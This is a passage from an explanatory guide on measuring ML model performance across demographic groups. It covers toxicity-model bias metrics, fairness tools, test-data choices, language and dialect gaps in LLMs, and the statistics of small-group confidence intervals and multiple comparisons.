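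Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote template sentences and filled each with about 50 identity terms in turn. They labeled "I am a …" as non-toxic, for example, and "I hate all …" as toxic. This gave them 77,000 sentences. Half of the sentences for each term were toxic, so any difference in results between terms had to come from the model.

They also tried to fix the problem by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the worst-affected terms. The variation in false positive rates between terms fell by 29%, whereas it rose by 5% in a control experiment that added the same number of randomly chosen passages. The AUC on ordinary comments was 0.960 without the extra passages and 0.959 with the balanced ones, so a leaderboard based on that score would have put the more biased model slightly ahead.

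For the model card, Mitchell and colleagues used an intersectional version of the template sentences to test versions 1 and 5 of Perspective's model. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", but version 5 performed much more evenly across the terms. They included both versions to show how much a model can change and why each release needs an updated card.

### Pinned AUC and why its creators abandoned it

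The toxicity card reports its results as *pinned AUC*, a metric that Dixon and colleagues invented because ordinary AUC can miss this kind of bias. In their example, simulated comments contain the word "tall", "average" or "short", and the model gives higher scores to all the "short" comments, toxic or not. It still separates toxic from non-toxic comments well within each group, with an AUC of 0.93, so the three results look equally good. Pooling all the comments lowers the AUC to 0.79, much as pooling patients from two hospitals did in the earlier example, but doesn't show which group is affected.

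To calculate the pinned AUC for a group, evaluators take comments from that group, add an equal number sampled from the whole test set, and compute the AUC of the mixture. In the simulated example, this comes to 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for each of the others.

In March 2019, two months after the conference where Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards, all five inventors of pinned AUC advised against using it on test data that weren't carefully balanced. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues demonstrated the flaw with version 1 of the toxicity model in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). The test set had 1,514 sentences containing "gay", half of them toxic. When the researchers randomly deleted half of the non-toxic ones, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, even though the model was exactly as biased as before.

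The cause is the same weighting of pairs that can distort any pooled AUC. The mixture contains four kinds of pair, each with one toxic and one non-toxic sentence. The shares below follow from the experiment's sentence counts. The last column shows how often version 1 scored the toxic sentence higher, as measured in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019).

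| Toxic sentence | Non-toxic sentence | Share of pairs before deletion | Share after deletion | Correctly ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gay" | "Gay" | 25% | 23% | 98% |
| "Gay" | Any term | 25% | 34% | 100% |
| Any term | "Gay" | 25% | 17% | 57% |
| Any term | Any term | 25% | 26% | Not given |

The model's bias shows up mainly when a harmless sentence containing "gay" is paired with a toxic sentence about somebody else. The model got only 57% of those pairs right, barely better than guessing. Deleting harmless "gay" sentences cut the share of such pairs from 25% to 17%, which raised the average.

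Real comments are rarely balanced. Borkan and colleagues had people label 1.8 million online comments. Overall, 8% were toxic, but the rate was 28% among comments that mentioned homosexual people and 15% among those that mentioned men. Pinned AUC would be unreliable on data like these. This flaw doesn't invalidate the toxicity card, as long as the intersectional version of the templates kept the even split. However, Mitchell and colleagues also suggested pinned AUC for model cards in general, and developers shouldn't follow that advice.

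Borkan and colleagues instead propose reporting the first three kinds of pair in the table separately. Separate results also show which way the model errs. If harmless comments about a group score higher than toxic comments about others, the model will produce false positives for that group at many thresholds. If toxic comments about the group score lower than harmless comments about others, false negatives are likely.

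They add two *average equality gaps*, one for toxic comments and one for non-toxic comments. The gap for non-toxic comments is the probability that a random non-toxic comment about the group scores higher than a random non-toxic comment from the rest of the data, minus one half. It is 0 if neither tends to score higher and 0.5 if the group's comments always score higher.

The later model looks worse on these measures than on pinned AUC. Between versions 1 and 6, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.96. When a harmless "gay" sentence was paired with a toxic sentence about another group, version 1 ordered the two correctly 57% of the time and version 6 did so 84% of the time. But the average equality gap for non-toxic sentences barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47, and version 6 still scored a harmless "gay" sentence above another harmless sentence about 97% of the time. A moderator who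 removes only the highest-scoring comments may never notice this, but one who reviews comments in order of score will keep seeing harmless comments about gay people near the top.

The templates also made both versions look better than they were. On comments written by real people, Borkan and colleagues found lower scores and more variation between groups. Version 6 had improved mainly on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated its extra training data.

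### What the format leaves open

Results tables get long quickly as factors are added. The smile detector has two factors with two values each, which makes four unitary groups and four intersectional ones. Reporting four error rates for each group and for the overall result takes 36 numbers. Adding the six Fitzpatrick skin types as a third factor would bring the total to 252 if the developers reported every combination.

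Mitchell and colleagues don't prescribe an order for reading the table, but it makes sense to start with the number of test cases in each group, since a rate based on 15 people isn't very reliable. The reader can then pick the error that would do the most harm in the intended use, find the group with the highest rate of that error, and check whether an intersectional group within it has an even higher rate. Developers could make this easier by putting that error and that group at the top of the table.

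A developer can also choose a threshold that makes the gaps look small. Suppose the company with the hiring model lowers its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. The model now misses 10 of the 500 qualified applicants in group 1 and 2 of the 40 in group 2, so the gap in false negative rates shrinks from 19 percentage points to 3. But it also flags 100 of the 500 unqualified applicants in group 1 and 36 of the 60 in group 2, so the gap in false positive rates doubles from 20 points to 40. If the company published only the false negative rates, it could truthfully claim that the model treats qualified applicants almost equally.

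Publishing all four error rates would expose this. Fixing a rule for the threshold in advance also helps. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments, then applied it to the template sentences. Small gaps between groups don't prove that a model is good. At a threshold of 0 the model flags everybody, so the gaps in false positive and false negative rates both vanish. When one group has a larger share of qualified applicants, no imperfect model can equalise all four rates.

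AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so users still have to choose one. The toxicity card gives no error rates at any threshold, although many users needed a threshold to turn scores into decisions. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found that researchers often chose an ad hoc threshold, such as 0.7, and that many didn't report it.

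Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a way to stay on a fixed version. When researchers rescored a popular set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A results table is therefore only useful if readers can tell which version it describes. Nobody will be able to repeat the tests after December 31, 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published the service's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study them.

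The format also doesn't guarantee that developers will think of the right factors. The toxicity card covers terms for sexual orientation, gender identity and race, but not the language or dialect of the comment. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which the service flagged African-American English too often and gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, compared with 0.97 for the same insult in English.

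Developers can make a model look better by leaving out a factor that would reveal its failures, just as easily as by choosing a favorable threshold. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that the format can't prevent this when they wrote that a card depends on its maker's integrity. Requiring developers to give reasons for each choice makes manipulation somewhat easier to spot, but an outsider needs the test data and the model's outputs to be sure.

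### Tools that calculate results by group

Developers can produce these tables with MetricFrame, a component of Fairlearn, an open-source Python package that began at Microsoft Research. The user supplies the correct labels, the model's predictions, one or more metrics and a column with each person's group. MetricFrame calculates the metrics for every group and the largest difference between groups. If the user supplies several group columns, such as race and sex, it calculates results for every combination. Since Fairlearn v0.10.0, it has also supported bootstrapping for confidence intervals.

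Fairlearn's documentation includes an example with five women and five men, in which the model selects 80% of the women and 40% of the men. All five women have positive labels, so their false positive rate would have a denominator of zero. The same can happen in real tables once developers divide a test set into enough intersectional groups.

Several other tools do similar work, but not all of them get regular updates. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* lists these releases as the latest in June 2026:

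| Tool | Main use | Latest release |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Measuring and reducing gaps between groups | June 2026 |
| Fairness Indicators | Results by group for models built with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software | June 2026 |
| Aequitas | Fairness audits and reports | February 2026 |
| AIF360 | A large catalogue of fairness metrics and methods | April 2024 |
| What-If Tool | Interactive exploration of groups | October 2021 |

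Fairlearn, Fairness Indicators and Aequitas are the safer choices for a new project. AIF360 and the What-If Tool may still work, but a developer should check that they run with current software before relying on them.

Google introduced its Model Card Toolkit in 2020 to automate much of the work of writing a model card. Google's *Model Cards* page still calls it "a valuable tool", but Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists its code as archived, with the last change in July 2023. The R package mlr3fairness has a simpler template, with the prompts from Mitchell and colleagues and blank spaces for the unitary and intersectional results.

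## Choosing the groups and building the test data

Software can calculate results by group only if the test data include each case's group. Evaluators therefore have to choose the groups, then find or build a test set with reliable labels and enough cases from each group. Barocas and colleagues describe these choices, using face recognition as their main example.

### The purpose and setting of the test

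An evaluator may want to know only whether a model's performance differs between groups, or also why. The American Civil Liberties Union set out to show that Amazon's face recognition software had such gaps. Researchers who tested commercial speech recognisers also tried to explain why the software made more errors for Black speakers.

Evaluations can be *confirmatory* or *exploratory*. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated in advance and must account for everything else that affects performance, such as lighting or pose, which is feasible only for a few groups at a time. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible gaps but can't establish whether they are real. Barocas and colleagues classify most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. Comparing dozens of groups to see which does worst is also exploratory, so a developer who does this should retest that group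 on new data before drawing a firm conclusion.

Evaluators can test a whole system or one of its components. A speech recogniser, for example, combines an acoustic model, which handles sounds, with a language model, which handles sequences of words. Testing the whole system shows the gaps that users will experience, and testing the parts helps locate the cause. Outsiders usually can't test the parts separately, but a well-designed test of the whole system can still point to the cause. The speech researchers compared Black and white people saying the same words, so they could be fairly sure that the acoustic models caused the difference.

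Testing a single component can also hide failures. If evaluators test face recognition only on photographs in which a detector has already found a face, the test will leave out everyone whose face the detector failed to detect.

The last choice is whether to test a system in the laboratory or where it is used. To test a face recognition lock on an office door, evaluators could run stored photographs through the software or ask employees to try to get in. The trial at the door includes the real lighting and the guard who can override the lock, but it costs more, and outsiders may not get permission to run it.

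### Social categories and observable properties

Evaluators can group people by social categories, such as race and gender, or by observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Social categories matter because a system that works badly for a disadvantaged group can add to existing injustice. But the definitions of these categories vary by time and place, and it can be hard to say who belongs to each one.

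Grouping people by observable properties avoids some of these difficulties, although evaluators still have to decide, for example, how short "short hair" is. It also serves a different purpose. If a face recognition system fails on people with long hair, the engineers fixing it need results by hairstyle. A regulator who wants to know whether the system locks out more women than men needs results by gender, even if hair fully explains the difference.

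### Self-reported, perceived and inferred labels

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, compare three ways to label people by demographic group. Asking people directly probably gives the most accurate labels, but many decline to answer. Paid annotators can supply the missing labels from photographs or text, but less accurately, and they can't determine some characteristics at all, such as sexuality from a picture of a face. Statistical inference is cheap and common. One American method predicts race from a person's name and postcode, but it uses only the six census categories, which put all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in one group.

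Self-reported labels are not always the best choice. If people discriminate by appearance, an analysis based on applicants' self-reported race can miss it, because others may perceive their race differently.

Wrong group labels can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a test set has 900 people from group A, with an error rate of 5%, and 100 from group B, with an error rate of 15%. An annotator mislabels a random 10% of each group. Those labelled B are now 90 people from B and 90 from A, so their error rate is 10%. The rate for those labelled A is 5.1%. The measured gap is about 5 percentage points instead of 10. Most of the change is in the small group's rate, because even a small fraction of the large group can make up much of the group labelled B.

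### Four sources of test data

Barocas and colleagues compare four ways to get test data:

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Group labels | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse an existing dataset | Lowest | Often too few people from small or intersectional groups | Often missing | Hard to get, because there is rarely a way to contact people |
| Scrape the web | More time than reuse; money varies | Good if evaluators pick the sites carefully | Evaluators usually have to add them | Hard to get |
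| Take data from the system's place of use | Varies | Matches real users, but may include few from small groups | Sometimes missing | Sometimes possible to ask |
| Collect data from people directly | Highest by far | Evaluators can recruit the groups they need | People can supply their own | Easy to ask for, and to pay for |

*Gender Shades* could not reuse existing face datasets because darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience. (Barocas and colleagues swap the two figures.) The researchers instead scraped parliamentary portraits, which were better balanced, but the study did not account for age, facial expression or glasses.

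Scraping also raises legal problems. A photographer may have licensed a picture for reuse without asking the person in it, and an Illinois law on biometric data has led to many lawsuits over such uses.

The place where a system will be used may have data before the system exists. Researchers tested models for predicting risks to children on past records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, before the county decided whether to deploy one. Such records match the people the system will be used on, but evaluators can't add cases that never occurred.

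Collecting new data is the best choice for a confirmatory test if the evaluator can afford it. Facebook, for example, paid actors to appear in videos and state their own age and gender. But the collection method can still exclude people. One study found that many people with disabilities could not record and upload the video or speech samples that might have improved systems for people like them.

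### Template and synthetic tests

Evaluators can avoid collecting data from people by writing the test cases themselves, as Jigsaw's researchers did with their sentences about identity terms. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, developed this approach into a general method called CheckList. The tester lists abilities that a language system needs, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

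- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple cases with known answers. "I didn't love the food" should count as negative.
- **Invariance tests** change something irrelevant, such as a person's name, and check that the output stays the same.
- **Directional tests** make a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint shouldn't make its score more positive.

A template such as "I [negation] [verb] the [noun]" can produce 6,000 test sentences from 10 ways to negate, 20 positive verbs and 30 nouns. Invariance tests are especially useful for comparing groups because the tester doesn't need to know the correct answers. The tester can take real comments, replace one name with another in each and count how often the result changes.

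Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. These are some of the failure rates from November 2019:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a person's name should not change the result | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Changing a place name should not change the result | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" are not negative | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

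A research model that scored 92.7% on a standard test set failed 84.8% of the sentences in the last row, so ordinary test data had evidently not covered such sentences well. In a separate experiment, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

The method still depends on the tester's imagination, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. Results also depend on the exact wording of the templates. When *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reworded templates with little change in meaning, the measured bias varied widely and sometimes changed direction. A result from one template is therefore weak evidence about a group, even if the template generated thousands of sentences.

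Synthetic dialect text may also differ less from Standard American English than real dialect writing does. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Standard American English texts scored above 0.98 against versions that a program had converted into African American English by fixed rules. Real tweets in African American English scored 0.92 against their standard rewrites. The comparison is rough because the two sets of texts came from different sources.

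### How evaluation choices can change the result

Small choices about groups and data can determine which group appears worse off. In *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) showed this for models that list the objects in a picture. They first tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on two collections of everyday photographs.

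Neither collection recorded people's gender, so Hall and colleagues followed earlier studies and inferred it from words like "man" and "woman" in the annotations. Annotators had often labelled pairs of animals "mother" and "child", so this method counted some animals as people. Removing those labels shrank the measured gap for recognising bears.

The metric used in earlier studies, *average precision*, caused a bigger problem. It is based on the share of flagged images that contain the object. Like the false discovery rate, this share depends on how common the object is. If fewer of the women's images contain a necktie, the metric will be lower for women even when the model is equally good at spotting ties in both groups.

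Hall and colleagues removed this effect by sampling one image with the object for every five without it, in both groups. CLIP's apparent advantage on images of women then shrank or vanished for umbrellas, dresses and hair, and the gaps for earrings and helmets reversed. Across all objects, CLIP did better on images of men under the corrected method, whereas the original method had shown no significant gap.

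A second study compared two models on photographs of household objects from different continents. The models' categories didn't match the dataset's labels, so someone had to pair them up. The choice of pairings changed the size of one model's measured gap for Africa. For bookcases, fixing the ratio of images changed which model had the bigger gap.

Some problems remained even with the better method, such as "base" often meaning a baseball base in the men's images but the bottom of an object in the women's. Hall and colleagues conclude that such measurements can guide a closer look at errors but can't certify that a model is fair. This is a good reason for model cards to state how developers assigned the groups and sampled the cases, since readers otherwise can't tell whether a poor result comes from the model or from the test.

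### How product teams make these choices

Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, tried the questions from Barocas and colleagues on working developers. They recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, whose products included chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. They interviewed a manager or other member of each team, then led two 90-minute workshops in which the team planned a disaggregated evaluation. Seven teams finished both phases.

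Many teams had trouble with the first step, choosing a metric. The text prediction team normally counted how often users accepted a suggestion, but its members doubted that this would reveal unfair treatment. On the fraud detection team, some members wanted a strict model and others didn't want to flag almost every client. One member said the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team left the decision to its customers, the money-transfer companies, and nobody consulted the people whose payments the model might block.

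Most teams had no way to consult the people their product might harm, so they relied on their own experience to choose groups. Demographic data was also scarce because company privacy rules restricted collecting it. Several teams considered asking fellow employees to volunteer their own details, but one participant pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us".

The teams also had to decide which groups to test first. They considered how serious the harm might be, but also how easily they could fix a gap, how bad the publicity would be and which markets mattered most to the business. One team thought about starting with speakers of British English because a fix would be quick, though Madaio and colleagues note that these speakers are unlikely to get especially poor results.

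Ten teams can't represent the industry, and most of these worked on language products. But Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so the participants probably cared more about fairness than most developers do. If they struggled to get data and time, other teams are unlikely to find it easier. Participants wanted their companies to provide a standard list of groups and a shared store of test data. This seems sensible, although a single list would not suit every product or country.

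### The case against collecting demographic data

Andrus and Villeneuve argue that collecting demographic data can harm the people it is supposed to help. A leak can expose them to discrimination or, in the worst cases, to detention or deportation. Organisations can also use the data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. After Grindr users learned that the dating app had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed it. The categories can also do harm, for example when a form or classifier has no category for non-binary people.

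They also object that a company holding the data gets to decide what counts as fair. It could adjust its system until the chosen numbers look good without improving anybody's experience.

Andrus and Villeneuve accept that discrimination is hard to prove without data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and local authorities failed to record patients' race, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

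Other replies try to make collection safer. Evaluators can make the records less specific so that nobody has a unique combination of details, or add random noise so that the results reveal almost nothing about any one person. They can also give the data to a trusted third party or calculate group totals from encrypted records. These methods protect against some leaks and misuse, but the first two can distort the results. None of the methods gives people a say in how the company categorises them.

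Andrus and Villeneuve therefore favour data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and decide together how others may use the data, and data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages the data. They admit that companies have little reason to deal with such bodies unless the law or public pressure forces them to.

A disaggregated evaluation needs group labels only for the test cases, so a developer can often pay a few thousand volunteers instead of recording the race of every user. This answers much of the privacy objection, but it doesn't address the objections of people who don't want the system at all. Barocas and colleagues note that people may see face recognition as a threat whether it works well or badly.

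### Groups for general-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model can do thousands of tasks, usually for people whose age, race and gender are unknown. Evaluators therefore often break down results by properties of the text, such as its language, dialect or topic, and by type of task.

When evaluators test for identity, they need to distinguish the user's identity from the identity of the people the text is about. A chatbot could answer questions about Black history well and still give worse answers to people who write in African American English. Jigsaw's templates tested only the identities mentioned in the text, so they could not reveal the toxicity scorer's problems with dialect. To test the user's identity, evaluators can add a line such as "I am a 70-year-old woman" to a question and check whether the quality of the answer changes.

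For languages, evaluators translate the same questions so that the content stays fixed. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on medical questions in nine languages. Two medical experts reviewed every translation. Average accuracy on multiple-choice and logical inference questions was lower in every other language than in English:

| Language | Average loss compared with English, in percentage points |
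|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

The researchers also grouped the languages by how much digital text and labelled data exist in them. In the lower-resource group of Thai, Swahili and Zulu, models lost an average of 16.7 points. Results varied widely within that group, as models did about as well in Thai as in Japanese, and far worse in Zulu.

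The best models had much smaller gaps. For the five proprietary models, accuracy was 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the lower-resource group than in the higher-resource group. Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, had nearly the same overall accuracy, 65.0% and 65.3%, but their gaps were 26.8 and 9.7 points. A clinic with Zulu-speaking patients could easily choose the wrong one if it looked only at overall accuracy.

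Translation quality affects these numbers. When the researchers used the original machine translations instead of the reviewed ones, scores shifted by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. These shifts are as large as the proprietary models' gaps, so a test that relies on unchecked machine translation can't measure such gaps reliably.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian languages, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 99.2 in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages on mathematical reasoning. On questions about a text, it scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages.

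Gaps can be larger when models have to act. In *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six websites, including a shop and a railway booking service, in five languages and gave models the same tasks in each. GPT-6 Luna completed 83.6% of the text-based tasks in English, but its success rate was 15.6 percentage points lower in Urdu and 14.7 points lower in Amharic. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost no more than 7.3 points in any language. All the models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one.

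Language gaps seem to be narrowing in translation. *M-GATE* (2026) found that average scores for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive models, while scores for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. But newer models don't always perform more evenly across languages. GPT-6 Luna's loss in Urdu was larger than the 9.3 points Monjur and colleagues measured for the older GPT-5.6 Luna.

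Evaluators can make a similar comparison between dialects of English, without translating between languages. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small, older models lost 7 to 20 points on one knowledge test when the questions were in Singaporean or African American English. However, those figures cover only questions that the models had answered correctly in standard English, so their accuracy could only fall, and any rewording would probably have made them miss a few.

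Yang avoided this problem by scoring every question in both dialects. The test had roughly 300 questions in each of four areas: algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning. All eight models did worse in African American English, by 1.5 to 5.7 points overall. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 91.1% right in standard American English and 88.0% in African American English. That three-point gap means about a third more wrong answers for the same questions.

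## Measuring small groups reliably

A model's measured accuracy is only an estimate of its true accuracy on similar cases, and the estimate is less precise for smaller groups. A three-point gap like the one Yang measured between two dialects is fairly good evidence of a real difference if it comes from about 1,200 questions, but almost no evidence if it comes from 30.

### The usual confidence interval

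Suppose the model's true accuracy in a group is p. Each test case scores 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. The variance of one such score, its average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent cases divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

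With many cases, the measured accuracy roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Nobody knows p, so testers substitute the measured accuracy p̂. The approximate 95% confidence interval is then

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

A measured accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of ±1.9 percentage points with 1,000 test cases and ±10.7 points with 30. Halving the width takes four times as many cases. If testers repeated the whole test many times on fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

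The n in this formula is the denominator of whichever rate the table reports. In a group of 200 patients with 20 melanomas, n is 20 for the false negative rate, so a group that looks large may be too small to reliably measure the error that matters most.

### Wilson intervals and the bootstrap

The formula is unreliable for small groups. With 27 of 30 cases right, it gives an interval from 79.3% to 100.7%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. With 30 of 30 right, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that 30 cases are enough to establish that the model never fails. The same problems arise in larger groups when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, because there are too few successes or errors for the normal curve to fit.

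Confidence intervals more often fail in less obvious ways. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions per test, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

Wilson's method, which produced the intervals for the hiring model earlier, avoids substituting p̂ for p in the standard error. It keeps every value of p that is within 1.96 of *its own* standard errors of the measured accuracy. Solving that condition for p gives

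(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 right | 88.1% to 91.9% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| 90 of 100 right | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 27 of 30 right | 79.3% to 100.7% | 74.4% to 96.5% |
| 9 of 10 right | 71.4% to 108.6% | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| 30 of 30 right | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |

The two methods give nearly the same results at 1,000 cases, so there is little reason not to use Wilson's throughout. A simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, also did well in the simulations.

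The bootstrap is more flexible because it also works for metrics with no simple formula, such as the ratio of two groups' error rates. To bootstrap a group of 200 cases, a program draws 200 cases from it at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and recomputes the metric. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. But resamples can only contain errors that are already in the sample. If the model got 30 of 30 cases right, every resample will also show perfect accuracy, and the interval will again have no width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small tests, much like those from the usual formula.

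The *meval* software tools for medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) sensibly use Wilson intervals for accuracy and similar rates and offer the bootstrap for other metrics. When a metric needs both sick and healthy patients and the group is small, the tools resample the two separately so that few resamples lack one or the other.

### How quickly the cases run out

Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnicities make 60 intersectional groups. A test set of 3,000 people averages only 50 per group, and with 50 people the usual 95% confidence interval around a rate of 90% is ±8.3 points.

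Groups in real data also vary widely in size. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups by sex, age and ethnicity, 8 had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

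Developers can work out before testing how many cases they need. They choose the smallest gap worth detecting and the *power*, which is the probability that the test detects a gap of that size if it exists. For two equal groups with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 680 cases per group. Detecting a drop to 80% takes about 200, and a drop to 70% about 60. Giving all 60 groups 680 cases would require a test set of about 41,000 people.

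If a model is 90% accurate on one group and 85% accurate on another, a test with 50 cases per group would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. The second group's accuracy would have to be as low as 68% for the test to detect the gap 80% of the time. When a model card reports "no significant difference" between groups of 50, the gap in accuracy could therefore still be large.

The simplest remedy is to recruit more people from small groups. For their chest X-ray test, Sutariya and Petersen sampled 35 positive cases of each label from each of five racial groups where they could, so that the largest group would not dominate. Even so, 35 cases are enough to detect only large gaps between groups.

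### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose a model is exactly 90% accurate in each of 50 groups, and testers measure each group with 100 cases. By luck, some groups will get harder cases than others. The lowest of the 50 measured accuracies will be around 83% and the highest around 96%. The testers could honestly report a 13-point gap between the best and worst groups even though the model is equally accurate in all of them.

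This bias affects worst-group accuracy and the largest difference between groups, which Fairlearn calculates. It gets worse with more groups and with smaller ones. It can also make a useless fix look successful. If the developer retrains the model to improve its accuracy on the group at 83% and tests it on new cases, that group's accuracy will probably be back near 90% even if the retraining did nothing.

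Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that several common summaries of the differences between groups are too high on average. For the variance of the group results, the excess is easy to calculate:

expected variance of measured results = variance of true results + average squared standard error

In the example, each group's standard error is 3 points, so the measured accuracies will have a variance of about 9 even though the true variance is zero. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance removes this bias, and any negative result is set to zero.

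Bootstrapping the summary doesn't solve the problem, because each resample adds more sampling noise to results that are already noisy. Lum and colleagues therefore correct for both the original noise and the noise from resampling. On a standard dataset for predicting income, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, while the corrected estimate did not.

### Correcting for many comparisons

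If testers compare 50 groups with a fixed target, each at the 5% significance level, and no group differs from the target, they should expect two or three false alarms. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 92%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 groups and a level of 0.05, a gap is significant only if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, is 0.001 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below. The *Holm* version applies the same limit to the smallest p-value, then 0.05/49 to the next, 0.05/48 to the one after, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. It also keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below and never finds fewer gaps, so it is the better choice.

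Both methods cost power. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% at the 0.001 level takes about 1,490 cases per group instead of 680.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are wrong. This differs from the confusion-matrix rate of the same name. Testers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and flag its group and all groups before it. Suppose the four smallest of 50 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0025 and 0.006, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni and Holm each flag one group. Benjamini-Hochberg flags three, because 0.0025 is below 3 × 0.001 but 0.006 is above 4 × 0.001.

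Testers can also run fewer tests by comparing each group with one reference instead of comparing every pair. With 60 groups, that takes 60 tests instead of 1,770. Sutariya and Petersen use a reference group and apply Holm's correction, but their choice of reference is a bit odd. They compare women under 25 with people who are neither women nor under 25, which leaves out men under 25 and women 25 or older.

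Corrections for multiple comparisons don't work if testers look at the results, pick the five worst groups and correct for only five tests. They have to correct for every group they looked at, or test the five again on new data.

### Guarantees that cover every group at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) develops methods for auditing many overlapping groups. It distinguishes *certifying* a group, which means stating with confidence that the model is good enough for it, from *flagging* a group, which means reporting that the model probably isn't. It applies a stricter standard to certificates because a false certificate does more harm than a false flag.

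To certify groups, the auditor computes bounds on how far each group's result is from a target, such as the overall error rate:

1. Measure the difference from the target in every group.
2. Resample the whole test set with replacement and measure all the differences again.
3. For each group, calculate how far the new difference is from the original one, and scale it so that tiny, noisy groups don't swamp the rest.
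4. Record the largest scaled change across all the groups.
5. Repeat this hundreds of times and find the value that 95% of the recorded maxima fall below.
6. Convert that value back into a margin for each group, which is wider for smaller groups.

If the largest error is within its margin, all the others are too. With enough data, there is therefore a 95% probability that *every* bound is correct. The auditor can see the results before choosing which groups to write about, as long as those groups belong to the original collection. Unlike Bonferroni, the method also takes advantage of the fact that results for overlapping groups, such as women and young women, tend to rise and fall together.

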